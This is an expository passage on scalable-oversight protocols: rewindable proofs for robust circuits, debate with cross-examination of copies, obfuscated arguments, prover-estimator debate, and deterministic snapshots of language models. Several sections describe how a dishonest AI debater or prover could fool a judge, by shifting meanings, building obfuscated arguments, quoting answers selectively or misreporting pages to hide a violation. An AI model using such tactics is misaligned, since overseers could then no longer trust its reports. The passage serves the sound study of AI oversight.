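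A third protocol is much faster for the verifier but relies on cryptography. The prover commits to its whole list of questions and answers with a hash tree. It then gives a succinct argument of knowledge, a short exchange showing that it knows a list that fits the commitment and makes the circuit output the claimed result. Finally, the verifier picks $2/\varepsilon$ positions at random, has the prover open the commitment there, and checks those answers against the oracle. If more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers are wrong, the sample misses all of them with probability at most

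$$(1-\varepsilon)^{2/\varepsilon} \leq e^{-2} \approx 0.14.$$

Another of their arguments doesn't need robustness, but it requires the oracle $O$ to be a low-degree polynomial over a finite field, such as a suitably extended database. The prover commits to a polynomial $G$ that encodes its questions to the oracle and a polynomial $F$ that encodes the answers. If the answers are right, $F(z) = O(G(z))$ for every $z$. The verifier tests this equation at one random point, which takes a single oracle query. If $F$ is wrong anywhere, the two sides are different polynomials and almost certainly differ at the random point.

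These protocols run without rewinding the prover. The hash-based protocol for robust circuits uses rewinding only in its proof of soundness, where an extractor rewinds a hypothetical cheating prover to the moment after it sent its commitment and recovers the full list of answers. If few of the answers are wrong, robustness means that the claim is true. If many are wrong, the random sample probably includes one of them, and a prover that still passes must have opened its commitment in two ways, which would break the hash function.

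### Rewinding as a step of the protocol

In October 2026, Guan and colleagues replaced the hash tree with actual rewinding. Their protocol works as follows:

1. The prover runs the circuit and records the oracle's answers and the value of every gate. It encodes this record as a long string, which it keeps.
2. In an interactive oracle proof, the prover convinces the verifier that the string is close to the encoding of a record in which every logic gate is correct and the output is $a$.
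3. The verifier picks $t = \lceil \ln 6/\varepsilon \rceil$ oracle gates at random, or all of them if there are fewer. With the prover's help, it reads the question and the answer recorded at each gate, and puts the question to the oracle.
4. The verifier accepts if the proof in step 2 succeeds and every answer it checked matches the oracle's.

The verifier reads the prover's strings by rewinding, as in the previous section's conversion, so the soundness error is the same as that of the underlying interactive oracle proof.

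The encoding makes mistakes in the logic easy to find. If the verifier sampled the unencoded record, it would probably miss one wrong gate among millions. An error-correcting code spreads each difference over many positions. For example, the pair $(3, 2)$ can be encoded as the eleven numbers $3 + 2i$ modulo 11, for $i$ from 0 to 10. Changing the 2 to a 4 changes ten of the eleven numbers, all but the one at $i = 0$. The code in the protocol is more elaborate, but any two of its encodings also differ in at least a fixed fraction of positions. A string with only a few errors is therefore close to just one encoding and identifies one record.

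An encoding can't expose a false oracle answer in this way. If the prover records a false answer and computes everything else correctly from it, no logic gate is wrong, and only a query to the oracle can reveal the false answer. To handle such answers, the protocol relies on robustness, which means that a false output requires many false answers.

In step 3, the verifier needs particular bits of the record, but the encoding mixes all the bits together, so the prover states the bits needed. The verifier multiplies each stated bit by a random number and adds the results. The prover then gives a short proof that the total agrees with the encoded string. If any stated bit is false, the total is also wrong, except with probability one over the size of the field.

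### Three ways to cheat

Suppose the claimed output is false. A cheating prover can get it accepted in three ways:

- Its string is not close to the encoding of any record with correct logic and output $a$, but it passes the proof in step 2. This has probability at most $1/12$.
- Its string is close to such an encoding, but the verifier reads a wrong bit from it in step 3. This also has probability at most $1/12$.
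- Its string is close to such an encoding and the verifier reads the right bits, but every sampled answer matches the oracle's.

In the last case, the record leads to a false output, so by robustness more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its oracle answers are wrong. The prover settled the string before the verifier chose its sample, so the sample misses all the wrong answers with probability at most

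$$(1-\varepsilon)^t \leq e^{-\varepsilon t} \leq \frac16.$$

The total soundness error is at most $\frac1{12} + \frac1{12} + \frac16 = \frac13$.

For $\varepsilon = 0.3$, $\ln 6/\varepsilon$ is about 5.97, so the verifier samples six answers. The chance of missing every wrong one is then at most $0.7^6$, about 12 per cent. To bring this chance below $2^{-41}$, the verifier needs 80 samples, since 80 is the smallest $n$ for which $0.7^n < 2^{-41}$. These numbers don't depend on how many oracle gates there are.

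The theorem reduces the overall error by repetition, as in the previous section. An error below $2^{-40}$ requires 26 runs, which take $26 \times 6 = 156$ oracle queries when $\varepsilon = 0.3$. Guan and colleagues implement a version that achieves the same error bound with about half as many queries, using a single run with 80 samples and stricter checks in the other steps.

### What the protocol costs

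Let $m$ be the length of the output and $S$ the number of gates. The comparison below of protocols for robust circuits omits constants, logarithmic factors and cryptographic parameters.

| Protocol | Sound against | Verifier's time | Oracle queries | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof, questions independent of answers | every prover | $\varepsilon \ell D + 1/\varepsilon + n$ | $1/\varepsilon$ | $D$ |
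| Proof, questions in $d$ levels | every prover | $d(\varepsilon \ell D + 1/\varepsilon + n)$ | $d/\varepsilon$ | $dD$ |
| Hash-based argument | efficient provers | $1/\varepsilon + n$ | $1/\varepsilon$ | constant |
| Rewindable proof | every prover the verifier can rewind | $n + m + 1/\varepsilon$ | $1/\varepsilon$ | $\log(n+m+S)$ |

The rewindable proof needs no cryptographic assumptions, and its verifier runs roughly as fast as the one in the hash-based argument. Its honest prover takes time proportional to the size of the circuit, plus a small term for the samples, while Chen and colleagues guarantee only that their provers run in polynomial time. For the company's records, the term $n$ means a computer has to go through all 500 pages, but the expert answers only about $1/\varepsilon$ questions.

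The last row leaves out the work of reading the entire circuit, which the verifier must do once, before the first check, because two circuits that differ in a single gate can give different outputs. The verifier can reuse this work for every later input, so the protocol suits an overseer that applies one fixed procedure many times. The theorem also assumes that each question to the oracle is short compared with the circuit. Chen and colleagues avoid the need to read the entire circuit by considering only circuits with a short description, from which a program can generate all the gates.

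### The digit experiment

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Their set-up came from an experiment by Irving and colleagues, in which debaters reveal a few pixels of an image to a judge that can't see the rest. The judge is a small classifier that guesses the digit from six nonzero pixels. When the six are chosen at random, it is right 59.4 per cent of the time.

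In the new experiment, the classifier serves as the oracle. Given six pixels of an image and a candidate digit, it returns yes if its guess is that digit. The circuit runs this check on many random sets of six pixels from one image and outputs whether more than half the results are yes. Guan and colleagues used 50 images and increased the number of oracle gates from $2^8$ to $2^{26}$, with a soundness error of $2^{-40}$. A few images had too few distinct sets of pixels for the largest circuits.

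The median robustness stayed between 0.30 and 0.32. The median number of oracle queries stayed between 74 and 80, as the sampling formula predicts for an error of $2^{-41}$. At the largest size, the verifier made about 840,000 times fewer oracle queries than evaluating the circuit directly would require.

The savings in time were smaller. With 256 oracle gates, the verifier took about 7,000 times as long as direct evaluation, and it became faster only at about seven million gates. For the largest circuit, with $2^{26}$ gates, it took 1.9 milliseconds, or 12% of the time for direct evaluation. That was only about four times the 0.45 milliseconds it took for the smallest circuit. For still larger circuits, the verifier's time would come closer to growing with the square root of the circuit's size, because the implementation arranges the encoded record in a square grid and reads 64 whole columns.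 This is faster growth than in the theorem. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation at the larger sizes, or 0.9 seconds for the largest circuit.

This comparison favours direct evaluation, because the experimenters had computed all the classifier's answers in advance, so each query was only a table lookup. If each query took a hundredth of a second, direct evaluation of the largest circuit would take almost eight days, while the verifier's 80 queries would take less than a second. The honest prover would also take almost eight days, because it makes every query.

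Guan and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and list several limitations. The verifier doesn't need a prover for a majority vote, because it could estimate the result by sampling about 80 sets of pixels itself. The protocol becomes necessary when a circuit processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, which the circuits in this experiment don't do.

The experimenters also selected the images, going through the test set in order and keeping the first 50 for which the 256-gate circuit accepted the correct digit with a robustness of at least $1/8$. If the correct digit received 59.4 per cent of the votes, matching the classifier's overall accuracy, the robustness would be at most about 0.09 and the verifier would need around 290 queries. They also computed each circuit's robustness exactly, which for a majority vote requires counting all the votes. An overseer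 without enough compute to run the computation would need some other reason to trust its value of $\varepsilon$.

The prover in the experiment was an ordinary program, not an AI model, and it was always honest. The results therefore measure the resources the protocol uses, while the evidence that it catches cheating comes from the theorem. The measurements also leave out the resources needed to save and restore the prover's state, although the verifier restores it before every query.

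### Rewinding compared with hashing

In a second experiment, Guan and colleagues measured how much time a prover saves when rewinding replaces cryptographic commitments. Nobody has implemented the protocols of Chen and colleagues, so the experiment used Flock, a fast 2026 system for proving that a program has correctly computed many values of the hash function BLAKE3. This computation has no oracle. Flock starts from an interactive oracle proof, has the prover commit to its strings with hash trees, and uses the Fiat–Shamir transformation to remove the interaction. Guan and colleagues kept only the interactive oracle proof and used rewinding instead of the commitments.

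Their prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times faster than Flock's. On the largest instance, with about a million BLAKE3 computations, it took 10.6 seconds instead of 19.8. They give three causes:

- The prover doesn't have to hash its strings.
- It doesn't have to compute them in full. A hash tree needs every symbol, but a rewindable prover can do the first part of the encoding when it settles a string and finish a row only if the verifier asks for it.
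- It can use weaker security settings. Flock's prover can try again in private until the hash gives it convenient challenges, so its designers aim for about $2^{128}$ work per round. A rewindable prover has one attempt per run, in view of the verifier, so an error of about $2^{-40}$ is enough. This also allows a smaller field, which halves the cost of the arithmetic.

Guan and colleagues report only the combined effect. The last saving comes from keeping the interaction, not from rewinding, since a prover that committed with hash trees but received live challenges would also have only one attempt at guessing them. The error of $2^{-40}$ is small even for heavy use, since a model that made a billion false claims would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of getting any of them accepted.

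### Which oversight tasks are robust

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement when the oracle is human judgment, because people make mistakes and a result that would change if a few of their answers did means little. They suggest that many tasks can be made robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

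Their example of a legal contract shows a difficulty with this. A contract is sound only if every passage is correct, so one bad passage in a thousand makes it unsound. Suppose five lawyers judge each of the 1,000 passages and the majority decides. This protects against occasional mistakes, but a prover can concentrate its lies on one passage. It needs to change only three of the 5,000 answers, so $\varepsilon$ is less than 0.0006 and the protocol calls for almost 3,000 samples, whereas asking one lawyer about every passage would take only 1,000.

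The company's records raise the same problem if a single page can prove a violation. The model can point to that page as a witness, but if it reports no violation, the expert has to read all 500 pages to be sure the model hasn't concealed one.

Robustness is more plausible for violations that leave traces in many places. Suppose the rule is to report a violation if more than 5 per cent of the pages show signs of it. If 15 per cent do, a model must misreport a tenth of the pages to hide the violation, and a sample of about 18 exposes it with probability at least $5/6$. If only 6 per cent do, the model can misreport just 1 per cent, and the sample must be about 180 to achieve the same probability. Borderline companies therefore require the largest samples, and they are where the overseer most needs a check. The report also covers many laws, and the circuit as a whole is only as robust as its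 most borderline verdict, so checking each law separately may take less work.

Human judgment also makes it harder for an honest prover to pass. In the theorem, the prover can consult the oracle any number of times, but a model can't ask the expert about every page and would have to predict the answers. The verifier rejects after a single mismatch, so a model that predicts each answer correctly 95 per cent of the time, independently, passes six checks with probability 0.74 but 80 checks with probability less than 0.02. A verifier could allow some mismatches, since a few of them don't change a robust output, but it would then need a larger sample to distinguish honest errors from lies.

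Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust, whether a theory of redundancy could make more of them robust, and how to check a task that the overseer can't describe. All of these protocols start from a circuit that the verifier knows but lacks the resources to run. To check the records, someone must first specify how judgments about individual pages combine into a verdict on each law.

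## Cross-examining copies of a debater

The protocols in the previous section start from a circuit that fixes in advance how small judgments combine into a result. Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, doesn't need such a circuit, because the two debaters break up the question themselves until they reach a point that a judge can settle. Rewinding entered debate because debaters needed a way to find out what their opponents had meant by an earlier statement.

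### Shifting meanings in human debates

In the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI tested debate with people in all the roles. According to *Writeup*, their 2020 account of the work, they took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful understanding but little calculation. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

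In the first debates, debaters exchanged free-text statements of up to 350 characters. These debates were unreliable even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. A dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it or reply with a new one. The team then divided the debate into rounds. Each debater supported a position with two to four claims and objected to the other's claims, and the next round dealt only with one disputed objection. Whoever won the last round won the debate. This made evasion harder, but an argument could have at most 250 characters. That was too few to define an unfamiliar concept, so a dishonest debater could decide afterwards what a statement had meant.

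One puzzle was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water doesn't spill over, because the extra ice below the waterline only makes up for the lost air. If it means the ice and air together, an increase would make the water spill over, but there is no increase. The argument needs both meanings, and the dishonest debater switched between them, talking about the ice alone when challenged on the increase and about the ice and air together when challenged on the spill.

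The honest debater could try to explain this to the judge, but explanations within the 250-character limit didn't work reliably. The judge couldn't simply penalise vague statements either, because the limit forced an honest debater to be vague too.

### The cross-examination rule

The team's remedy was to let a debater question the opponent as the opponent was when making the statement. Instead of writing an argument, a debater may do the following:

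1. Choose an earlier claim, objection or cross-examination answer by the opponent.
2. Create a copy of the opponent at the moment just after writing it.
3. Ask the copy a question of at most 200 characters. The copy answers in at most 200 characters.
4. Quote the question and the answer to the judge.

The debater may ask the question a moderate number of times, such as ten, and choose which answer to quote. The judge sees only the quoted answer, so the questioning takes none of the judge's time.

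Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rule with prime numbers. Suppose a dishonest debater claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater supports this by saying there are three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". Both statements are true if both ranges include 5. The honest debater asks a copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy says no, the second count is wrong, since 7 is the only prime left. If it says yes, the two ranges overlap, so adding the counts doesn't give the total. The copy doesn't know which step the honest debater will attack, so it can't choose the meaning that protects that step.

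In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask copies of its opponent whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. Either answer shows which step to attack. If the copies disagree, the honest debater can quote the contradiction. If they refuse to choose, it can reword the question to meet their objections, then quote the refusal as evidence of evasion.

### Playing the game without copies

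Nobody can copy a person as they were at an earlier moment, so Barnes and colleagues describe three versions of the game, and the one for machine-learning systems uses real copies. With language models, this may not require a saved snapshot. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that one can question the same model after removing earlier messages of the debate from its context.

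In the version for two people, the debaters backtrack if an answer surprises the questioner. They return to the round the question was about, the opponent commits to the answer, and they replay the debate from there. This could take exponentially long, and a losing player could keep backtracking to avoid defeat, so this version relies on good faith.

The remaining version uses teams of two, and one member of each team leaves the room before the debate. Suppose Alice suspects that Bob has changed the meaning of a statement to suit his later argument. Bob's partner reads the debate only up to that statement and answers the same question. Alice's partner then reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins. The OpenAI team hadn't tested this version, and a reader of the write-up found a flaw. A blind guess is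 right half the time, so a team that expects to lose should always make the challenge. *Debate update*, a December 2020 follow-up by Barnes and Christiano, describes a simpler rule, in which a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate answers the cross-examination.

The evidence that cross-examination helped is informal. Barnes and colleagues call it promising in several practical examples, but they give no figures for judges' accuracy with and without it, and they don't claim to have reached the 90 per cent target. Most of the testing was internal, because their debate rules still had many easily found failures. They also thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat cross-examination.

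### From PSPACE to NEXP

The theoretical case for cross-examination is stronger. An ordinary debate can't settle problems outside PSPACE, because a program with enough memory to hold the transcript can search every possible debate to find who wins with best play. If an argument depends on an object too large for the transcript, the debaters can only describe it, and a dishonest debater can change the description to suit each challenge, as in the iceberg debate.

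A variant of the first section's NEXP example uses a short program to describe a logic formula with $2^{100}$ variables. Given a number $i$, the program prints the $i$th clause, which involves three variables, for example "$x_a$ or not $x_b$ or $x_c$". The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. Every problem in NEXP can be translated efficiently into this form.

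Alice says that such an assignment exists. In an ordinary debate, Bob could name a clause and ask for its three values, and Alice could make up values that satisfy it. She can do this for any single clause, even if no assignment satisfies them all. With cross-examination, the debate goes as follows:

1. Alice claims that a satisfying assignment exists, and the judge saves a snapshot of her.
2. Bob names a clause, and the judge runs the program to find its three variables.
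3. The judge asks three copies of Alice, all restored from the snapshot, for one value each. No copy learns which clause Bob named or which other variables it contains.
4. Alice wins if the three values satisfy the clause. Otherwise Bob wins.

Let $f(v)$ be the value that a copy gives for variable $v$, and let $C_i$ be the $i$th clause, with variables $a_i$, $b_i$ and $c_i$. If the formula is satisfiable, an honest Alice settles on one satisfying assignment, such as the first in a fixed order, and all her copies answer from it. She wins whichever clause Bob names. If the formula is not satisfiable, $f$ is still an assignment, however Alice produces her answers, so it violates at least one clause. Bob names that clause and wins. Alice can therefore win against best play exactly when

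$$\exists f\;\forall i:\quad C_i\bigl(f(a_i), f(b_i), f(c_i)\bigr) = 1.$$

Each "there exists" here ranges over whole functions, each with $2^{100}$ values, rather than only over messages short enough to write down, as in an ordinary debate. Yet the judge runs one short program and reads three bits.

If Alice's copies make fresh random choices, they may not follow a single function $f$. In that case, take for each variable the value that the copies give at least half the time. If the formula is unsatisfiable, these values violate some clause. Bob names it and asks about each of its variables ten times. The chance that he never hears the more common value of a particular variable is at most $2^{-10}$, so he can quote all three values that violate the clause with probability at least

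$$1 - \frac{3}{2^{10}} \approx 0.997.$$

The argument resembles the colouring check in an earlier section, except that an opponent chooses what to check. Multi-prover proofs rely on random checks, so they first have to translate the formula into polynomials. Bob makes this translation unnecessary because he knows where the assignment fails, even if it violates only one clause in $2^{100}$.

The proof relativises for the same reason. Suppose some rules of the formula depend on a lawyer's judgment. For example, a few hundred variables might spell out a sentence, and a rule might require $x_a$ to record whether the lawyer would call that sentence fair. If Bob names this rule, the judge gets each variable from a separate copy of Alice, shows the lawyer the sentence and compares the lawyer's verdict with $x_a$. The lawyer only has to judge actual sentences, whereas the polynomial method also requires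 her answers at points that don't correspond to any sentence.

The proof works only if Bob can find the violated clause, and for this he may need to know how Alice would answer $2^{100}$ questions. Barnes and colleagues assume that the debaters are copies of one system, so each knows everything the other knows. Two copies can start with the same knowledge, but if one builds a case for the claim and the other builds a case against it, each may reach conclusions that the other hasn't. A rewindable proof doesn't need this assumption, because the verifier makes its own random checks.

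### Checking a single step

Real debaters have limited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore designed doubly-efficient debate, in which an honest debater needs little more computation than the task itself, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge also needs few human judgments. The paper's definition of cross-examination lets the debaters and the judge question copies of a debater that can't communicate with each other, and lets the judge read only selected parts of the transcript.

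Their simplest protocol with cross-examination uses only the selective reading. Alice writes out all $T$ steps of a computation, Bob names a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step with at most one query to a human. Without cross-examination, Alice states the contents of the computer's memory halfway through the computation, Bob says which half contains an error, and they continue with that half. The judge then has to read the whole memory about $\log_2 T$ times. For a million steps and a million bits of memory, that is about 20 million bits, whereas checking a single step requires reading only the few entries that the step uses.

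The debaters need copies of each other when human judgment varies. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and the instructions say to exclude studies with clear flaws. She states a probability of $3/4$ that a human rater would find a flaw in a particular study. The debaters then need a random answer that is yes with that probability, and neither should be able to influence it. Alice asks a copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a copy of Alice for another. They add the numbers and drop the whole part, so 0.8 and 0.6 give 0.4. Since 0.4 is less than $3/4$, the answer is yes. Neither copy has seen the other's number, so the result is random as long as one debater is honest. If Bob thinks $3/4$ is wrong, he stops the debate and the judge asks human raters. Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to $3/4$.

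This version needs another condition, because small errors in the probabilities could add up over a long computation. If each probability changes by at most $\delta$, the probability of the final answer must change by less than $K\delta$, for some constant $K$. The honest debater then wins at least three times in five, and repeating the debate can raise this. The number of human judgments depends on $K$ but not on the length of the computation. However, the protocol as stated takes

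$$192\,(150K)^2 \ln 100$$

samples to settle a dispute, or about 20 million when $K = 1$. The proof aims to show how the cost grows, not to make the constants small, but an overseer couldn't use these numbers with human raters.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a circuit with $s$ gates, a judge has to read at most $\log_2 s + 3$ bits of the input and the transcript. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads $\log_2 s$ bits to find out which gate Bob named, then three more for the values of that gate and its two inputs. With about a million gates, this takes 23 bits.

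The same method, applied to the judge, extends the result to every problem in PSPACE. The debaters hold an ordinary debate, Alice writes out gate by gate how the judge's procedure would evaluate it, and Bob points to an error. Since that procedure has polynomially many gates, the judge reads only $O(\log n)$ bits for an input of length $n$. The problems that debate can decide with $O(\log n)$ queries are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a version of PSPACE in which the judge also receives a fixed piece of advice for each input length.

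The judge can't do much better. With $\ell$ queries, each chosen based on the previous answers, the judge can reach fewer than $2^\ell$ positions, so any result that depends on all $n$ input bits requires at least $\log_2 n$ queries. Letting the judge choose randomly lowers this minimum by at most three queries.

In this 2026 paper, "cross-examination" means only that one debater writes out a computation and the other picks a step for the judge to check. Nobody questions a copy, so the result doesn't show how well copies expose a shifting meaning. It also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The number of bits is a poor guide to the time a person would need, because a judge can check one gate without context but must know what the terms mean to check one step of a legal argument.

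### Selective quotation and honest mistakes

Letting debaters choose which answer to quote helps an honest debater catch an opponent who answers at random, as in the satisfiability example. It also helps a dishonest debater. Suppose an honest debater's copies misunderstand a question 5 per cent of the time. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one bad answer is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40,$$

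and the dishonest debater can quote only that one. The judge could ask to see all ten answers. One odd answer among nine that agree looks like a slip, while an even split looks like evasion. But ten answers can take up 2,000 characters, eight times the limit for an argument.

An honest debater may also contradict itself because it never considered the point. Barnes and colleagues note that even "weight" has two reasonable meanings in the iceberg puzzle, the downward force on the iceberg and its mass times gravity, which differ slightly because the surrounding air supports some of the iceberg. A debater who wrote "weight" without considering the difference has no settled meaning for a copy to report. A commenter on the write-up worried that a dishonest debater could ask questions so obscure that honest copies would disagree. The judge is instructed to assume that one debater never lies or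 misleads, so a judge who mistakes an innocent contradiction for a lie will decide against the honest side.

Training might also be unstable. The rule rewards debaters for agreeing with copies of themselves on their own side while being unpredictable to a copy on the other side. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of one another and teammates lose unless they make the same move. Any reasoning that helps a player coordinate with a teammate also helps the opponents predict the move. Barnes and colleagues suspect that this game has no equilibrium, meaning no stable pair of strategies for training to settle on.

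### Flaws that neither debater can find

A more serious problem, which Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated arguments problem, remains even if the copies answer perfectly. They found that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument that both debaters know is wrong, although neither can find the error.

They describe a general method for constructing such arguments in formal logic. Suppose $F$ is false. The dishonest debater picks a statement $A$ that seems about 50 per cent likely to be true, and argues:

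- $A$ is true.
- If $A$ is true, then $F$ is true.

Exactly one of these statements is false, the first if $A$ is false and the second if $A$ is true. The debater then splits each statement in the same way, using new statements that are also about 50 per cent likely. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 statements, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. An honest opponent who has to choose a statement at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the flaw.

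Cross-examination doesn't help, because the dishonest debater can commit to all 1,024 statements in advance, and its copies will defend them consistently without changing the meaning of any. In the proof for NEXP, these statements correspond to an assignment that violates a clause Bob can't find.

Barnes and Christiano also give the example of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. A fast test shows it isn't prime. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can choose a number $X$ and argue that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$ and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which one could use the answers to factor the number. They don't think this example would defeat a debate in practice, since the judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. They were more concerned that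 they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and that these looked like honest ones.

The judge can't reject every argument in which the opponent claims there is a flaw without locating it, because a dishonest opponent can make the same claim about an honest argument. Any step the judge checks will be correct in an honest argument and almost certainly correct in an obfuscated one.

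This greatly weakens the theorems' guarantees for real debaters. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if both debaters can do only polynomial-time computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which contains problems with a written proof of manageable length that an efficient randomised algorithm can check. The gains from PSPACE and NEXP disappear. Larger arguments are trustworthy only if they are robust, like the computations in the previous section. Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by accepting this limit, since Alice has to write out the whole argument and an honest Bob can check every step.

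### Estimating instead of refuting

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a debate in which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. He only has to estimate how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true:

1. Alice states her answer, and Bob gives a probability for the original claim.
2. Alice divides the claim into a few subclaims. Bob gives a probability for each, taking into account the answers to the earlier ones.
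3. Alice picks a subclaim to examine further and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the last two steps with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a human can judge.

Alice earns a reward proportional to Bob's error if she names its direction correctly, and loses the same amount if she names the wrong direction. Before the last round, the error is the difference between Bob's probability for a claim and the probability implied by those he gives its subclaims. In the last round, it is the difference between his probability and the human's judgment. The rewards increase from round to round, so if Bob has been lying, an honest Alice can recover her earlier losses when the human's judgment shows this.

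Suppose Alice divides a false claim into four parts, exactly one of which is false, and nobody knows which. Bob gives each part a $1/4$ chance of being false. Alice can't benefit from Bob's failure to find the false part, because she can't find it either. She will probably pick a true part, where Bob's estimate is off by only $1/4$. If she keeps doing this, his estimate is off by at most $1/16$ in the next round and by less than a thousandth after five rounds.

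In general, Bob can produce estimates that Alice can't distinguish from the truth on average, using not much more computing power than she has. But the work grows with the number of subclaims $q$ by a factor of $q\,2^{2q}$, which is 1,024 for four subclaims and more than ten million for ten. Each claim must therefore be divided into only a few subclaims.

The last round also uses copies. Alice must provide each piece of the underlying evidence without any other debate context, so she can't adapt the evidence to the course of the argument.

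An honest Alice wins only if she can answer the subclaims in her argument and the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities hardly affect the conclusion. The main theorem requires that if every probability changes by less than $\epsilon$, the conclusion's probability changes by less than $\epsilon/2$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the limit is 0.005. An argument with ten independent steps that must all be true fails, because lowering each step's probability from 1 to just above 0.99 can lower the conclusion's probability by almost 0.1. A majority vote of five independent pieces of evidence passes, because the same change lowers the conclusion's probability by only about 0.00001.

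If Alice's argument doesn't meet these conditions, she may lose even though she is right, but a dishonest Alice gains nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as a requirement for usefulness, not for safety. The exception is their suggestion to make an unstable argument stable by collecting many pieces of evidence for each claim and taking a vote. This works only if the evidence is sufficiently independent, which the protocol doesn't check. For example, five witnesses who all read the same mistaken report would give Alice a stable argument for a false conclusion.

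If both conditions almost always hold and training reaches the equilibrium they describe, Alice's answers are correct with probability greater than $1 - 4\epsilon$, or 96 per cent when $\epsilon = 0.01$. This is an average over the questions used in training, so the overseer can't tell from it which answers are wrong. They could include the answers to the questions that matter most.

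## Saving and restoring a real AI system

Cross-examination and rewindable proofs both treat a restored model as the same party at an earlier moment. This is true by definition in the mathematics, because the prover is a function. On a real server, it is true only if someone saves the right data and the computation resumed from that data gives the same result every time.

### What a snapshot must contain

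A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token, and a program called the sampler picks one, usually with the help of random numbers. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) sets out what has to stay the same for the output to repeat exactly: the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), the formats in which the machine stores numbers, every detail of the hardware and software that affects the arithmetic, the prompt, and the state of the sampler.

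The server also caches intermediate results. For each token, every layer of the model computes numbers called keys and values, which the model uses to process later tokens. Caching them means the server doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the state of a request as the text so far, this cache and the sampling settings, and ties the random number generator to the request. The cache could in principle be recomputed from the weights and the text, but the recomputed values can differ slightly from the saved ones, so a faithful snapshot includes the cache.

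An AI agent has further state, such as files, notes it keeps between sessions, and open connections to tools like a web browser. Even the honest prover in Guan and colleagues' protocol would probably need a program to encode the values of millions of gates, and that program's memory would then be part of the prover's state.

How much of this someone can restore depends on their access. The table covers the case where a developer runs the model on its own servers and has let an auditor use them.

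| Part of the state | Outside user | Auditor | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and software | No, and the developer may change them | Yes, if the developer keeps the old version | Yes |
| Text so far | Only the visible part | Yes, including hidden instructions and reasoning if the developer shares them | Yes |
| Cached keys and values | No | Yes | Yes |
| Random seed | Only if the service accepts one | Yes | Yes |
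| Memory, files and tool sessions | Only those on the user's own machine | Those on the servers the auditor can use | Those on its own machines |
| Messages sent and actions taken | No | No | No |

An outside user can delete the later messages of a conversation and send the earlier ones again. This restores the text, but the user is no longer questioning the same prover if the developer updates the model between two questions or the service carries over information from past conversations. If the weights are public, anyone with enough hardware can run the model with the same control as the developer.

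An auditor may also want evidence that the restored model is the one that took part in the original conversation. *DiFR* (2025) describes the simplest check, which is to run the model again on the same input and test whether the output is identical. This requires deterministic routines and the same model, software and type of processor, but many deployments use several kinds of processor and customised software.

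### Why the same input can give different outputs

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports a test of Qwen3-235B-A22B, a model with public weights. The experimenters sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with random sampling switched off, so the sampler always picked the highest-scoring token. They still got 80 different texts. The 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

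The cause is rounding, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, each 4 disappears in the rounding and the total is 1000. If it adds in pairs, $1000 + 4$ rounds to 1000 and $4 + 4$ is 8, so the total is 1008, which rounds to 1010.

Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, mostly on processors called GPUs, and the order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on the size of the batch. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a GPU with only one sum of four numbers to do splits it between two processing units, but a GPU with four such sums gives each one to a single unit. A user's result can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The server as a whole is still deterministic, as Thinking Machines Lab points out, because exactly the same set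 of requests gives the same output, but an individual user has no control over the other requests.

A difference in the last digit usually doesn't matter. But when two tokens have almost equal scores, it can change which one scores higher, and every later token is then generated from different text. Zhao and colleagues cite tests of hosted models in which the best and worst task scores from supposedly deterministic runs differed by up to 70 per cent.

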